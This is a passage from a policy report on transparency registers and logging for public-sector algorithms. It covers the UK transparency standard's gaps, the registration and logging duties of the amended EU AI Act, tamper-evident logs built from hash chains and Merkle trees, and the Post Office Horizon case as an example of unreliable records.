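The borrowed test also lacks a safeguard in the original, which lets someone whose request is refused complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator. Here the request is hypothetical, so nobody learns of the refusal or can contest it. Outsiders can still send a real request about a tool, but they must first suspect that it exists.

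Departments have less freedom to claim commercial secrecy. The policy states that broad use of this exemption would defeat the standard's purpose, and that firms selling tools that affect the public should accept openness. Departments should make this clear when they invite bids.

The guidance strongly recommends that public bodies complete a record even when they cannot publish any of it. An oversight body with the power to see confidential papers could ask for these records, and a department that had none would have to explain why.

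### How many tools are missing?

The number of records has grown quickly since the government made the standard compulsory.

| Date | Published records | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 6 | Voluntary |
| March 2024 | 7 | First phase begins |
| January 2025 | 33 | Scope policy one month old |
| Early May 2025 | 59 | Version 4 of the template released |
| April 2026 | 125 | Deadline for departments has passed |
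| July 2026 | 133 | Arm's-length bodies still joining |

The National Audit Office audits central government for parliament, and its March 2024 report, *Use of artificial intelligence in government*, provided the first serious evidence of a gap. Of the bodies that answered its survey, 37% had deployed AI. Only eight of 32 organisations said they were always or usually compliant with the standard, Computer Weekly reported, when the repository held seven records. The standard had been compulsory for barely a month, so the survey mostly measured how little the voluntary version had achieved.

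A year later, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, was still dissatisfied. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), it criticised slow progress, found that too few departments were reporting on their algorithms, and asked DSIT for a compliance update within six months.

The government responded mainly by pledging that departments would publish records by the end of 2025 for all the in-scope tools they had identified as of March 2025. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that they did so and calls the result "a full picture" of central government's use of data and algorithms.

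That description is overstated, because the pledge did not cover tools that departments found or adopted after March 2025, and it excluded their arm's-length bodies. Some of these bodies, such as the prison and probation service, hold great power over individuals. The Government Digital Service did not begin a campaign to help public bodies map their tools until July 2025.

The larger problem is that the progress report omits the number of tools that departments had identified. Without it, nobody outside government can check that the pledge was met or calculate coverage. The government may not know the total either. Murray told parliament in February 2026 that no single mandatory mechanism counted every AI tool in operation (Murray, 2026, *Government Departments*). Asked that month whether the government kept a register of its AI systems, Murray pointed to the ATRS.

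Parliament has not always received current figures. In November 2025 Murray put the total at "over 36", although the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) gave the total as 59 six months earlier. The same post mentions 26 recent records from central government and 10 from devolved and local bodies, which add up to 36, so the minister's office may have mistaken these recent records for the total.

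The Netherlands Court of Audit could estimate coverage because it compiled its own list. In the UK, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, keeps an independent list of automated government tools. Such a list can be used to identify missing records but not to determine the total number of tools, because it includes only those that outsiders have discovered.

### Does failure to publish carry a penalty?

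No law punishes a department that does not publish a record. Murray described the ATRS as a policy mandate enforced through spending controls, under which a team requesting a budget for an in-scope tool must commit to publishing a record before it receives the money.

The instructions to departments are less strict. According to *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), teams must explain how they are meeting the commitment if their request has a high risk rating or needs close central control. A team that answers "no" must give its reasons but is not automatically rejected. Spending controls are also most effective when a team needs new money, and they give central government little power over a tool that a department already owns and can adapt with its existing staff.

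Civil society groups have asked for the standard to be put into law. In March 2024, the Public Law Project's *The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard and the need for a statutory duty* (2024), an open letter with a wide range of signatories, urged the government to include it in a data protection bill then before parliament. In December 2024, the House of Lords debated Lord Clement-Jones's bill on public authorities' algorithms. Four days later, DSIT published 14 new records. The minister cited them in a follow-up letter, DSIT's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* (2025), while defending the policy mandate.

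In June 2023 the government argued against legislation on the grounds that technology moves fast and a fixed legal standard might not keep up, but promised to reconsider once the transparency standard had matured. The template has since changed several times, which gives the argument some support. But a statute could require publication and leave the template to guidance, so the need for flexibility does not rule out legislation.

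Calls for regulation have continued since the government declared its pledge fulfilled. In September 2026, the Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* described the public sector's adoption of AI as opaque and unaccountable, with support from Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green MPs.

When the concern is gradual capture, the strongest reason to put the standard into law is that ministers currently set its scope, run the spending controls, and could narrow or abandon the requirement without a vote in parliament. A statutory duty would not stop a determined government with a majority, but that government would have to repeal the law in public or break it.

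## Registration and logging under the EU AI Act

UK ministers can narrow their transparency standard without a vote, but no national government can change the EU AI Act on its own. The Act is a regulation, which binds every member state directly. The EU's institutions can still amend it, and did so before most of the duties for high-risk systems had begun. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, shortened one of the Act's registration forms and postponed those duties. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, those not part of a regulated product such as a lift or a medical device, now begin on 2 December 2027. The Act therefore has no results to compare with the Dutch or British ones, so its worth as a check on power has to be judged from its text.

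The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, while a deployer uses the system. Both definitions appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A public authority that builds a tool for its own staff is both a provider and a deployer.

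The Act covers only systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, so it would not ordinarily cover Income Check, the hypothetical welfare tool, which is a simple rule engine. Some rule-based software does qualify, however, and the 2026 amendment's list of AI technologies includes expert systems. Suppose the supplier replaces Income Check's rules with a model that scores applicants by how closely they resemble past fraud cases. The new version is a high-risk system because its use appears in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses.

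### Who must register, and what they enter

*Article 49*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the provider of a listed system to register itself and the system in an EU database before selling the system or putting it into service. A public authority that intends to use the system must then register itself, select the system in the database and register its use. This duty also applies to anyone acting on the authority's behalf, so a ministry cannot avoid it by paying a contractor to run the system. Private deployers acting for themselves have no such duty, as the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database confirm.

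The two registrations support each other. Under *Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition, a public authority that finds a high-risk system missing from the database must not use it and must inform the provider or distributor. An authority that used an unregistered tool would be breaking the law from the first day, even if the tool harmed no one, while a missing Dutch entry breaks at most a political agreement. Hiding a purchased tool would also require both the provider and the authority to stay silent, though an authority that built its own tool could hide it alone.

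*Annex VIII* of the Act, in the European Commission's edition, lists the information that providers and deployers must register. A provider enters its name, the system's trade name and intended purpose, a short description of its data and operating logic, its status and the member states where it is available. The provider also uploads the instructions for use and a declaration of conformity, in which it affirms itself that the system meets the Act's requirements. The deployer enters its name, a link to the provider's entry and a summary of its fundamental rights impact assessment and, where the law requires one, of its data protection impact assessment.

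These summaries would fill a gap in the Dutch register, where most of the entries that auditors examined left the impact assessment field empty. But deployers write the summaries themselves. The 2026 amendment also lets them meet parts of the fundamental rights assessment by referring to their data protection assessment, which saves work but may make the published summaries less detailed.

Outsiders may learn most from the instructions for use. Article 13 of the Act requires these instructions to explain, where relevant, how a deployer can collect, store and interpret the system's logs. A journalist could use them to learn what kind of audit trail a benefits tool leaves, then ask a regulator or a court to obtain the relevant part.

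The European Commission runs the database. *Article 71*, in the Commission's edition, requires most of it to be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable, so a research group could download the entries every month and compare them. These copies would be useful because Annex VIII requires organisations to keep their entries up to date but doesn't require anyone to publish the earlier wording. The database must also name the people who are responsible for registering a system and can legally represent the organisation, which is more specific than the job titles in UK records. However, those people may not control the tool, and the database has no field for who can change its instructions.

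Two groups of systems are harder to find. For AI that serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply or road traffic, providers register at national level, and Article 49 does not require member states to publish the entries. When a provider tests a high-risk system in real conditions before launch, only the Commission and the supervising authorities can see the entry, unless the provider agrees to publish it. In the UK, by contrast, a central government department's duty to publish begins when a tool enters a pilot.

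### Police, borders and national security

For law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, Article 49 moves registration to a secure, non-public section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access. Article 74 requires those authorities to be data protection authorities or bodies appointed under the same conditions, which include independence from the government.

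The closed section also holds less information. The table compares it with the two kinds of public entry, one for ordinary high-risk systems and one for systems a provider has declared exempt.

| Information | High-risk system, public entry | High-risk police, migration or border system | Exempted system, public entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, system name and purpose | Public | Authorities only | Public |
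| Data used and operating logic | Public | Not entered | Not entered |
| Member states where it is available | Public | Authorities only | Not entered since the 2026 amendment |
| Instructions for use | Public | Not entered | Not entered |
| Public body that uses it | Public | Authorities only | Not entered |
| Summaries of impact assessments | Public | Not entered | Not entered |

A supervising authority that opened the closed entry for a police tool would learn that the tool exists, who supplies it, what it is for and which force uses it. The entry would not show what data the tool processes or whether the force had found any risk to fundamental rights. The authority can request documents with this information, but the entry gives it little basis for deciding which of many tools to examine first.

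Some secrecy is justified because a detailed description of a tool could help suspects evade it, but this hardly justifies hiding a system's name and general purpose. Dutch and British police forces have already published entries for some of their tools. Article 49 does not stop a police force from also publishing an entry in a national register, so the Dutch entries can remain. In a country without such a register, the Act does not require the police to publish anything.

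Some sensitive state uses of AI fall outside the closed section. Systems that help judges research the law or establish facts belong in the public part of the database, as do tools that assess benefit claims. A government that automated its courts or welfare offices would have to list those systems publicly to comply with the Act.

Article 2(3) of the Act, in Osborne Clarke's copy, excludes AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of organisation carries out the work. A private contractor that analyses intercepted messages for an intelligence service is therefore as exempt as the service itself. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act would still cover police use of the same software to investigate burglaries. For an excluded system, the Act requires neither logs nor even the closed form, so oversight depends heavily on which activities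 a government describes as national security.

### Providers that exempt their own systems

A provider can also decide that its system is not high-risk although its use is on the list. *Article 6*, in the European Commission's edition, allows this when the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. At least one of four conditions must also apply:

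| The system is intended to | A possible example in a welfare office |
|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming forms by type |
| Improve the result of work a human has finished | Correcting the language of a caseworker's letter |
| Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it | Finding offices that treat similar claims differently |
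| Prepare for an assessment | Translating an applicant's documents |

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, such as their economic situation or behaviour. The scoring version of Income Check does this, so its supplier could not exempt it. The definition might also cover a tool that picks out individual caseworkers who often overrule the software, even if its supplier presented it as a harmless search for unusual patterns.

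The provider makes this judgement alone, before launch. It must write down its assessment, give it to a national authority on request and register the exempted system in the EU database. The 2026 amendment kept the registration duty, which the European Union described in the preamble as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But the amendment deleted two fields from the registration form, one for a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and one for the member states where the system was available.

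The entry now shows which of the four conditions the provider relied on, but not why the provider believed it applied or where the system is in use. The deployers' duty to register covers only high-risk systems, so no welfare department has to declare that it uses an exempted one. If a supplier wrongly classified a tool as preparatory and sold it to forty authorities in six countries, the public would see one entry that listed none of those authorities or countries.

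For an exempted police or border tool, the non-public registration form omits even the condition the provider relied on for the exemption. It also does not list member states, because that field was deleted, though Article 49 still refers to it, presumably through an oversight. The supervising authority would have to ask the provider for the written assessment.

The trimmed form still improves on Dutch practice in one respect. A Dutch organisation can leave out an algorithm it considers unimportant without telling anyone, but under the Act a provider that exempts a listed system must say so publicly, under its own name. Competitors, journalists and regulators can search for exemptions that look doubtful, such as one for a "preparatory" tool whose advertisements promise to cut caseworker numbers.

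The Netherlands Court of Audit described an incentive to classify systems as lower-risk, and that incentive remains. Providers have also had to prepare without settled guidance. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, but a draft of its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* was still open for consultation that July.

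A system's role can also grow after its provider has exempted it. If caseworkers began to treat a document summary as a recommendation, the tool would influence decisions in practice while its entry still listed it as preparatory. Article 25 makes an organisation the provider of a high-risk system if it repurposes an ordinary one for a high-risk use, so a welfare department that did this deliberately would have to register the system. The rule is less useful when the purpose changes through habit, without a deliberate decision.

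### What a system must log

The Act's logging rules cover records that a system generates itself, as distinct from the register entries that describe it. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's edition, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For most systems, the Act defines these events only by their relevance to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may become dangerous or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor the system once it is in use, and helping the deployer monitor its operation.

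These purposes come from product safety law, which is mainly concerned with products malfunctioning. A benefits tool that two advisers to the mayor had turned against the mayor's opponents might work perfectly. For benefits tools, Article 12 names none of the items that Cobbe and colleagues advise organisations to record, such as software versions and the actions of human users. The supplier of Income Check could log them all, but it could probably also defend a much sparser log of errors, restarts and unusual scores.

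The reference to substantial modification seems more promising for detecting the second sign of gradual capture, in which control over a system's instructions narrows to a few people, but it may miss some important changes. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A provider could plan from the start for the customer to adjust the score at which the tool refers someone for investigation. Lowering that score for one district would then not be a substantial modification, and Article 12 would not clearly require a log of the change or of who made it.

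#### The stricter minimum for face recognition

For remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance without their active involvement, the Act does set out a minimum. The system must be able to record:

- when each use began and ended
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data, such as a face, that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

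The last item shows that lawmakers can require a log to name officials when they think it important. Article 14 normally requires two people to verify each match separately, although national or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. No similar rule requires a benefits tool to record which caseworker accepted a score.

The third item covers only searches that produce a match. If officers searched for the faces of forty journalists and found no match, the minimum log would show that someone had used the system, for how long and with which database, but not whose faces they had searched for. This protects the privacy of people who are not in the database, but it also hides part of the evidence of an improper search.

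#### The missing standard

Providers would normally look to a technical standard to decide which events to log. When a provider follows a harmonised European standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that the system meets the corresponding legal requirement. In July 2026 the EU cited the late arrival of standards as one of its main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging by AI systems, was still a draft in 2025.

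The content of such a standard could matter more for detecting capture than any field in the EU database. If it defined every change to a threshold or rule as a relevant event and required logs to identify who approved the change, suppliers across Europe would have a strong reason to build this into their products. If it covered only technical faults, a supplier could comply fully and still leave auditors with little to examine. Article 12 also does not require logs to be tamper-evident, that is, built so that later changes or deletions can be detected.

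### Who keeps the logs, and who can demand them

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control. Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep them for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and lasts at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, can override this by requiring longer storage or earlier deletion.

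Who controls the logs depends on where the software runs. If Income Check runs on the welfare department's own servers, the department has the logs. If the supplier hosts it, the supplier may have most of them, and an auditor who asked only the department could get very few of them.

The Act gives several bodies a way to obtain logs:

| Who asks | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| A national supervising authority | Article 21 lets it obtain the logs a provider controls, after a reasoned request. Deployers must cooperate with its actions |
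| A body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality body | It can request information through the supervising authority, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer where necessary |
| The EU's AI Office, part of the Commission | It can order access to certain systems, inspect premises and copy records |
| A person affected by a decision | They can complain and, in many cases, demand an explanation, but the Act does not give them the logs |

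The second route changed in 2026. Article 77 now directs equality bodies and similar institutions to send their requests to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, which must respond without undue delay. The European Union presented this as a clarification, and the institutions keep any power they have under other laws to question an agency directly. But an equality body without such powers depends on the regulator, so a government could slow an investigation by influencing that regulator alone.

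The AI Office has the strongest tools, but its remit is narrow. It supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both. It also supervises systems that belong to the largest online platforms and search engines. If a ministry rented an assistant from a large AI company to assess benefit claims, the AI Office could investigate the company, while the ministry would remain under national supervision. Exclusions from its remit include systems that police or border authorities provide themselves.

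A company that breaches most of these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary of the amended Act. Each member state decides to what extent it will fine its own public authorities. Fines may therefore threaten suppliers more than the agencies whose leaders might misuse the suppliers' products.

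### A benefits tool and a police face search

Suppose the city's welfare department uses the scoring version of Income Check, and a regional police force uses another fictional tool to compare security camera stills with custody photographs. Both organisations do only what the Act requires.

| | Income Check, scoring version | Police face search |
|---|---|---|
| The public sees | The supplier, the purpose, the data used, the operating logic and the instructions for use. The department's name and summaries of its assessments | Nothing in the EU database |
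| The regulator can see | All of that, the written assessments and technical documents, and the logs that still exist | The closed entry, the times of searches, the databases, the matched faces and the people who verified them. Also notes in police files and an annual report |
| Nobody may be able to see | Who lowered the score threshold, or why a caseworker accepted a score, if the supplier did not provide for recording it | The faces in searches without a match, if the police file does not include them |
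| Nobody can see after deletion | Individual scores and decisions | The details of individual searches, apart from what the police file preserves |

The department must also tell applicants that it uses the tool. An applicant who was refused support could demand an explanation of the decision and complain to the regulator. If members of a union that opposed the mayor compared their letters, they might notice that the tool was referring an unusually large number of them for investigation. They would then need the regulator to check this against the logs of all applicants, but the logs probably would not include union membership.

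The police have to meet conditions that do not apply to the welfare department. When they use the tool to search for a particular suspect or convicted person, Article 26 requires them to request permission within 48 hours from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They do not need permission for the first identification of a potential suspect if objective facts link that person directly to the offence. The Act also prohibits untargeted searches that have no connection to a crime, a threat or a missing person.

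These rules create a second record outside the software. The police must document every use of the tool in the relevant file and show it to the regulator or the data protection authority on request. They must also report on their use to both authorities each year. An investigator could compare the number of sessions in the logs with the number of uses in the files and ask about any difference. This is a better check than either record alone, because someone trying to hide a search would have to keep it out of both.

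The police may withhold sensitive operational data, which the Act defines as data whose disclosure could endanger criminal proceedings, and they will usually be the first to decide what qualifies. Their annual report may combine figures from several deployments. If an authority refuses permission for a search, the police must stop and delete the personal data linked to it. Deletion protects the person they searched for, but it also removes some of the evidence of what the officers tried to do.

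Suppose a minister wanted to identify people at peaceful demonstrations. Officers could treat a blocked road as the offence and each face near it as a potential suspect. Every search might then have a plausible entry in a police file. Only someone who read many files together would notice that most of the offences were trivial and most of the suspects belonged to the same movement. The regulator would have the power to review the files this way, but the public would have no database entry it could use to press for a review.

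### Six months against several years

Logs kept for six months show only part of a capture that takes years. Suppose caseworkers overturn 20% of Income Check's recommendations when the scoring version starts, and that this share falls steadily to 2% over three years, or by half a percentage point a month. An auditor who arrives at the end and finds only the minimum six months of logs will see the fall from 5% to 2%, but not the earlier fall from 20% to 5%. A manager could easily explain the smaller fall as an improvement in the model.

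By contrast, Article 18 requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. In the third year, the auditor could therefore read a full account of how the designers meant caseworkers to review the scores, but might have no logs from the first two and a half years to show whether the caseworkers did so.

There are good reasons to keep logs only briefly, and keeping every line for ten years might well do more harm than good. Income Check's logs contain people's earnings, and the police tool's contain faces. Years of stored logs would tempt hackers, and a government that had already captured an agency could search those logs for disloyal officials.

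However, much of the long-term evidence does not require personal data. A department could delete individual cases after six months but keep monthly figures on how many recommendations caseworkers overturned, how long they spent on each case and how often someone changed the threshold. Those figures would let the auditor see the whole decline. The Act permits this but does not require it. A regulator could also argue that six months is too short for a benefits tool, because the retention period must suit the system's purpose and disputes over benefits can last much longer.

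The 2026 amendment offers a partial remedy by letting the AI Office order a company to retain all the data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. National market surveillance authorities do not share this power, so the regulators that supervise most public bodies cannot rely on it. An order also comes too late for logs the company has already deleted. The AI Office can pursue an infringement for up to five years after it ends, but by then the logs that could prove it may have been gone for four and a half years.

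### When the duties begin

The 2026 amendment replaced the single starting date for listed systems, 2 August 2026, with a longer timetable. The amendment gives the dates now in force, as does Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the consolidated text.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | The main duties begin for new stand-alone high-risk systems |
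| 2 August 2028 | They begin for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |
| 31 December 2030 | AI components of the EU's large migration, border and justice databases must comply, if they were in use before 2 August 2027 |

The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 49, which requires registration, is in the fifth, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the first section, so providers probably have nothing they must register until December 2027. Article 26's ban on public authorities using unregistered systems also starts then.

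If a provider launches a high-risk system before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply to it only once someone significantly changes its design. The cutoff applies to the launch of the first unit, so a company that sells a benefits tool to one municipality in November 2027 can keep selling the identical tool to others. None of these municipalities has to register it until August 2030 unless the design changes significantly.

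This treatment spares authorities the cost of replacing working software at short notice. It also benefits authorities that buy early and then adjust their systems in small steps, which is how gradual capture would proceed. A department that installed the scoring version of Income Check in November 2027 could use it for more than two and a half years before the Act required anyone to register it or keep logs.

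## Keeping logs complete and unaltered

The EU AI Act leaves most logs with the body that uses a system or the company that supplies it. If the city's auditors suspected the welfare department of misusing Income Check, the hypothetical benefits tool, they would have to rely on logs that the department or its supplier had months to edit. They would need to know whether anyone had changed the entries since the software wrote them, and whether the software had recorded every event. Cryptography can show whether entries were changed, but the auditors need information from outside the department to tell whether any events went unrecorded.

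### A hash chain with three entries

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, while changing a single character gives a completely different one. A good hash function also makes it infeasible to find a second text with the same hash. In a hash chain, the software hashes each new log line together with the hash before it:

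h(i) = H(h(i−1) || e(i))

Here e(i) is log line i, H is the hash function, and || joins the two pieces end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value, h(0).

Suppose rule R17 in Income Check refers applicants for investigation when the income in their tax file exceeds what they declared by more than a threshold. One morning the software writes the three lines below. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

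| i | Log line e(i) | h(i) as first written | h(i) after someone alters line 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:41 Case 48213, gap of 270, referred under R17 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:52 Adviser 02 lowers the R17 threshold from 250 to 100 | b940 | 2fd3 |
| 3 | 10:05 Case 48219, gap of 130, referred under R17 | 5a08 | e61c |

Weeks later, an official replaces "Adviser 02" with "Legal team" to make it look as if the legal team had reviewed the lower threshold. When an auditor recomputes the chain, line 1 still gives 7c1e, but line 2 gives 2fd3 instead of the stored b940. Line 3 no longer matches either, although nobody edited it, because its hash is calculated using the hash of line 2. The auditor learns that someone has altered the log and that the first change is at line 2, but cannot recover the original wording from the hash. Deleting or reordering lines also causes a mismatch.

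*NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on sealing the records of AI agents, traces this old technique to Haber and Stornetta, who linked hashes to time-stamp documents.

A hash chain alone offers little protection against tampering by the department itself. An official who can edit line 2 can usually also replace the hashes b940 and 5a08 with 2fd3 and e61c, and the altered log will then pass every check. A computer can do this quickly, even for a log with millions of lines.

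In Schneier and Kelsey's partial solution, the logging machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, derives the next key from it by a calculation that nobody can feasibly reverse, and erases the old key. A group that took control of the machine in June could forge entries from June onwards, but would not have the key for March. The scheme works rather well against gradual capture because the group could not rewrite the record of its rise. But it requires that someone outside the department holds the first key and that nobody inside has kept a copy.

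### Why an outsider must hold the latest hash

A simpler safeguard is to send the latest hash to someone outside the department. If the department sends 5a08 to the city's audit office at 10:10, changing any of the three lines later will produce a chain that ends in a different hash. The audit office has to store only a short code, and it learns nothing about the claimants from it.

The hash should be sent together with the number of entries in the log. Otherwise, someone could cut off the last entries, leaving a shorter chain that is still internally valid. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) analyses this kind of truncation for networks of small devices. Its proofs assume that the outside party holding the hash is secure.

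How often the department lodges a hash also matters. If it lodges one every midnight, its staff have until then to rewrite the day's events. An hourly hash would leave them at most an hour, and it would cost the audit office almost nothing.

The recipient must also be independent of the body under suspicion. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes this point about AWS CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service for its cloud customers. The service supplies digests for checking that logs are intact, but customers must trust Amazon to operate it honestly, so the digests don't help in a dispute with Amazon. Citizens would have to trust a city in the same way if it logged its own welfare tool on its own servers.

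In a gradual capture, the audit office might come under the group's control. The department could therefore send each hash to several recipients, including at least one beyond the government's reach, such as a newspaper or a foreign university. The recipients would have to compare the hashes they received, because otherwise the department could keep two versions of the log and send the hash of one to the audit office and the hash of the other to everyone else.

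### Proving one entry among a million

To check that her own case was in a hash chain, an applicant would need every later entry, or at least its hash, up to the lodged value. A Merkle tree makes the check far shorter. For a log of four lines, the software hashes each line, hashes the first two results together and the last two together, then hashes those two new results into a single hash called the root. The department lodges the root with outsiders.

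To prove that line 3 is in the tree, the department gives the applicant the hash of line 4 and the combined hash of lines 1 and 2. She hashes line 3, combines the result with the hash of line 4, combines that with the hash of lines 1 and 2, and checks the outcome against the lodged root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A single entry doubled 20 times makes a log of about a million, so proving that an entry is in a log of that size takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with a common hash function that produces 32 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) reports that 3 kilobytes of proof were enough for 80 million events in a tree-based log that Crosby and Wallach designed.

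This matters for confidential records such as Income Check's logs, because the department can publish the root and give each applicant a proof for her own case without showing her anyone else's. The department should add a random number to each line before hashing it. Otherwise, an applicant could guess the contents of a neighbouring line and test each guess against its hash.

The tree also makes it easier to delete personal data without losing the ability to detect tampering. Once the legal retention period ends, the department can delete the text of a line but keep its hash. If a copy of the line turns up later, for instance in a court file, comparing it with the hash will show whether it is genuine.

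### Certificate Transparency

The same structure already protects much of the web. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a digital document in which a certificate authority vouches for the site's identity. A certificate issued to the wrong person could let a criminal impersonate the bank. Certificate Transparency counters this by recording certificates in public logs that operators can add to but cannot rewrite without being detected. *Right to History* reports that the logs now cover billions of certificates.

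The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft specification from a body that sets internet standards, explains how outsiders can check log operators' conduct. An operator that accepts a certificate returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. Anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log, and if the operator cannot supply it, the timestamp is evidence against the operator. A second kind of proof shows that today's log contains everything in an earlier version. Monitors keep their own copies of the log and look for certificates that nobody should have issued.

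Major browsers reject certificates that lack such timestamps, so certificate authorities have a strong incentive to log the certificates they issue. Website owners also have good reason to watch for certificates issued in their names. Neither incentive currently exists for government decisions. Certificates are also public, whereas outsiders monitoring a welfare log would see only hashes. They could confirm that nobody had rewritten the log, but only claimants and authorised auditors could judge whether its entries were true.

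### Events that never reached the log

All of these methods protect only what the software wrote. If Income Check writes nothing when one of the mayor's advisers approves a payment by hand, the chain will be intact but the payment will be missing from it. A false entry that is logged on time will also pass every check. Even under proposals to log all government use of AI, auditors would still have to establish that the logs covered every use.

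They can do this by comparing the log with a count that the department does not control. Suppose the city's bank made 10,000 income support payments in March, but Income Check logged only 9,940 approvals. That leaves 60 payments, or 0.6%, without a logged approval. Some may have an innocent explanation, such as an approval logged on the last day of February or a payment that staff made by hand while the software was down. The auditor asks the department to account for all 60 and checks who received the money.

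The auditor has to match payments and approvals one by one, using a case number that appears in both records. If the auditor compared only the totals, an official could hide sixty unlogged payments by adding sixty invented approvals.

Refusals are harder to reconcile because they don't appear in the bank's records. If the group in power used the tool against its opponents, the decisive evidence would concern people who received nothing. The auditor would need an independent count of applications, perhaps from the postal service or a separate online portal, to check that every application had been approved, refused or was still pending.

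A stricter rule would make a decision valid only if it had a receipt from the log. Income Check would send each approval to a log outside the department, and the bank would pay only after verifying the signed receipt. A court could treat a refusal as void if the letter carried no valid receipt. Officials would have a reason to log everything, much as certificate authorities do. The bank or the court would have to enforce the rule, because a department that checked its own receipts could also waive the requirement.

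*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) tests one component of this kind, which issues a lasting receipt for an AI system's decision under a policy and can later recover the record. It treats the overhead of this durability as something to measure, and notes that fast tamper-evident logging is still an active research problem. Requiring receipts also creates an institutional risk. If the log fails on the day benefits are due, thousands of people go without money, so the city will want an emergency procedure that works without receipts. That procedure would be the obvious way to avoid the log, so auditors would have to review every use of it.

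### How staff get around record-keeping

Record-keeping also depends on the people whose work it covers. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners in 21 countries who managed, built or used algorithmic systems. They found that 87% of the practitioners' organisations recorded information about these systems automatically, but 47% still kept some records by hand, which a hash can't protect until someone types them in.

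Twenty-three respondents reported that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described colleagues who made mass changes to information so that it met their performance targets, then reversed the changes after the audit. This may leave no trace in an ordinary database, because the final state matches the original. An append-only log keeps the changes and their reversals as separate entries. An auditor who saw thousands of edits the week before a visit and thousands of opposite edits the week after could reasonably infer that the data had been altered for the audit.

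The survey is weak evidence about how often this happens in government. Its respondents came from an online platform, many worked in commerce, finance or professional services, and most had no more than five years' experience. Not all the resistance was dishonest. Some employees struggled with the technology, and others became depressed or less focused. Half the respondents said that record-keeping had improved their organisation.

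The survey suggests that auditors should expect some evasion even where nobody is trying to seize power. A group that was trying to do so could hide among the ordinary offenders, which makes it more important to look at who benefits from gaps in the logs.

### The Post Office Horizon system

The British Post Office relied for years on computer records that it did not fully control. From about 1999, its branches used Horizon, an accounting system run by the technology company Fujitsu, which calculated how much cash each branch should hold. When a branch held less, the Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster who ran it, and in many cases prosecuted. The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) dealt with 42 people convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting on the basis that Horizon was reliable. The barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court reports in *Hamilton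 & Ors v Post Office Ltd* (2021) that the court quashed 39 of the convictions.

In a civil claim by sub-postmasters, the High Court judgment *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) found numerous bugs in the Horizon software that had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees had known before the launch that Horizon could show losses or gains that were not real.

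The Post Office could have used better evidence than it did. Fujitsu kept audit data that recorded every keystroke at the counter, and the Post Office had a contractual right to it. But it had to request the data from Fujitsu, which charged for such requests, and in disputes the Post Office consulted its own management data instead. Horizon gave sub-postmasters no way to record a dispute, and they could see their own transaction logs for only 42 days, later extended to 60.

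Fujitsu staff could also insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and an inserted transaction would look like the sub-postmaster's own. Fraser found that the logs of what these privileged users did were badly deficient:

| Period | What the logs recorded about privileged users |
|---|---|
| Before 2009 | Nothing, because the logs did not exist |
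| 2009 to July 2015 | Only when a user logged on and off |
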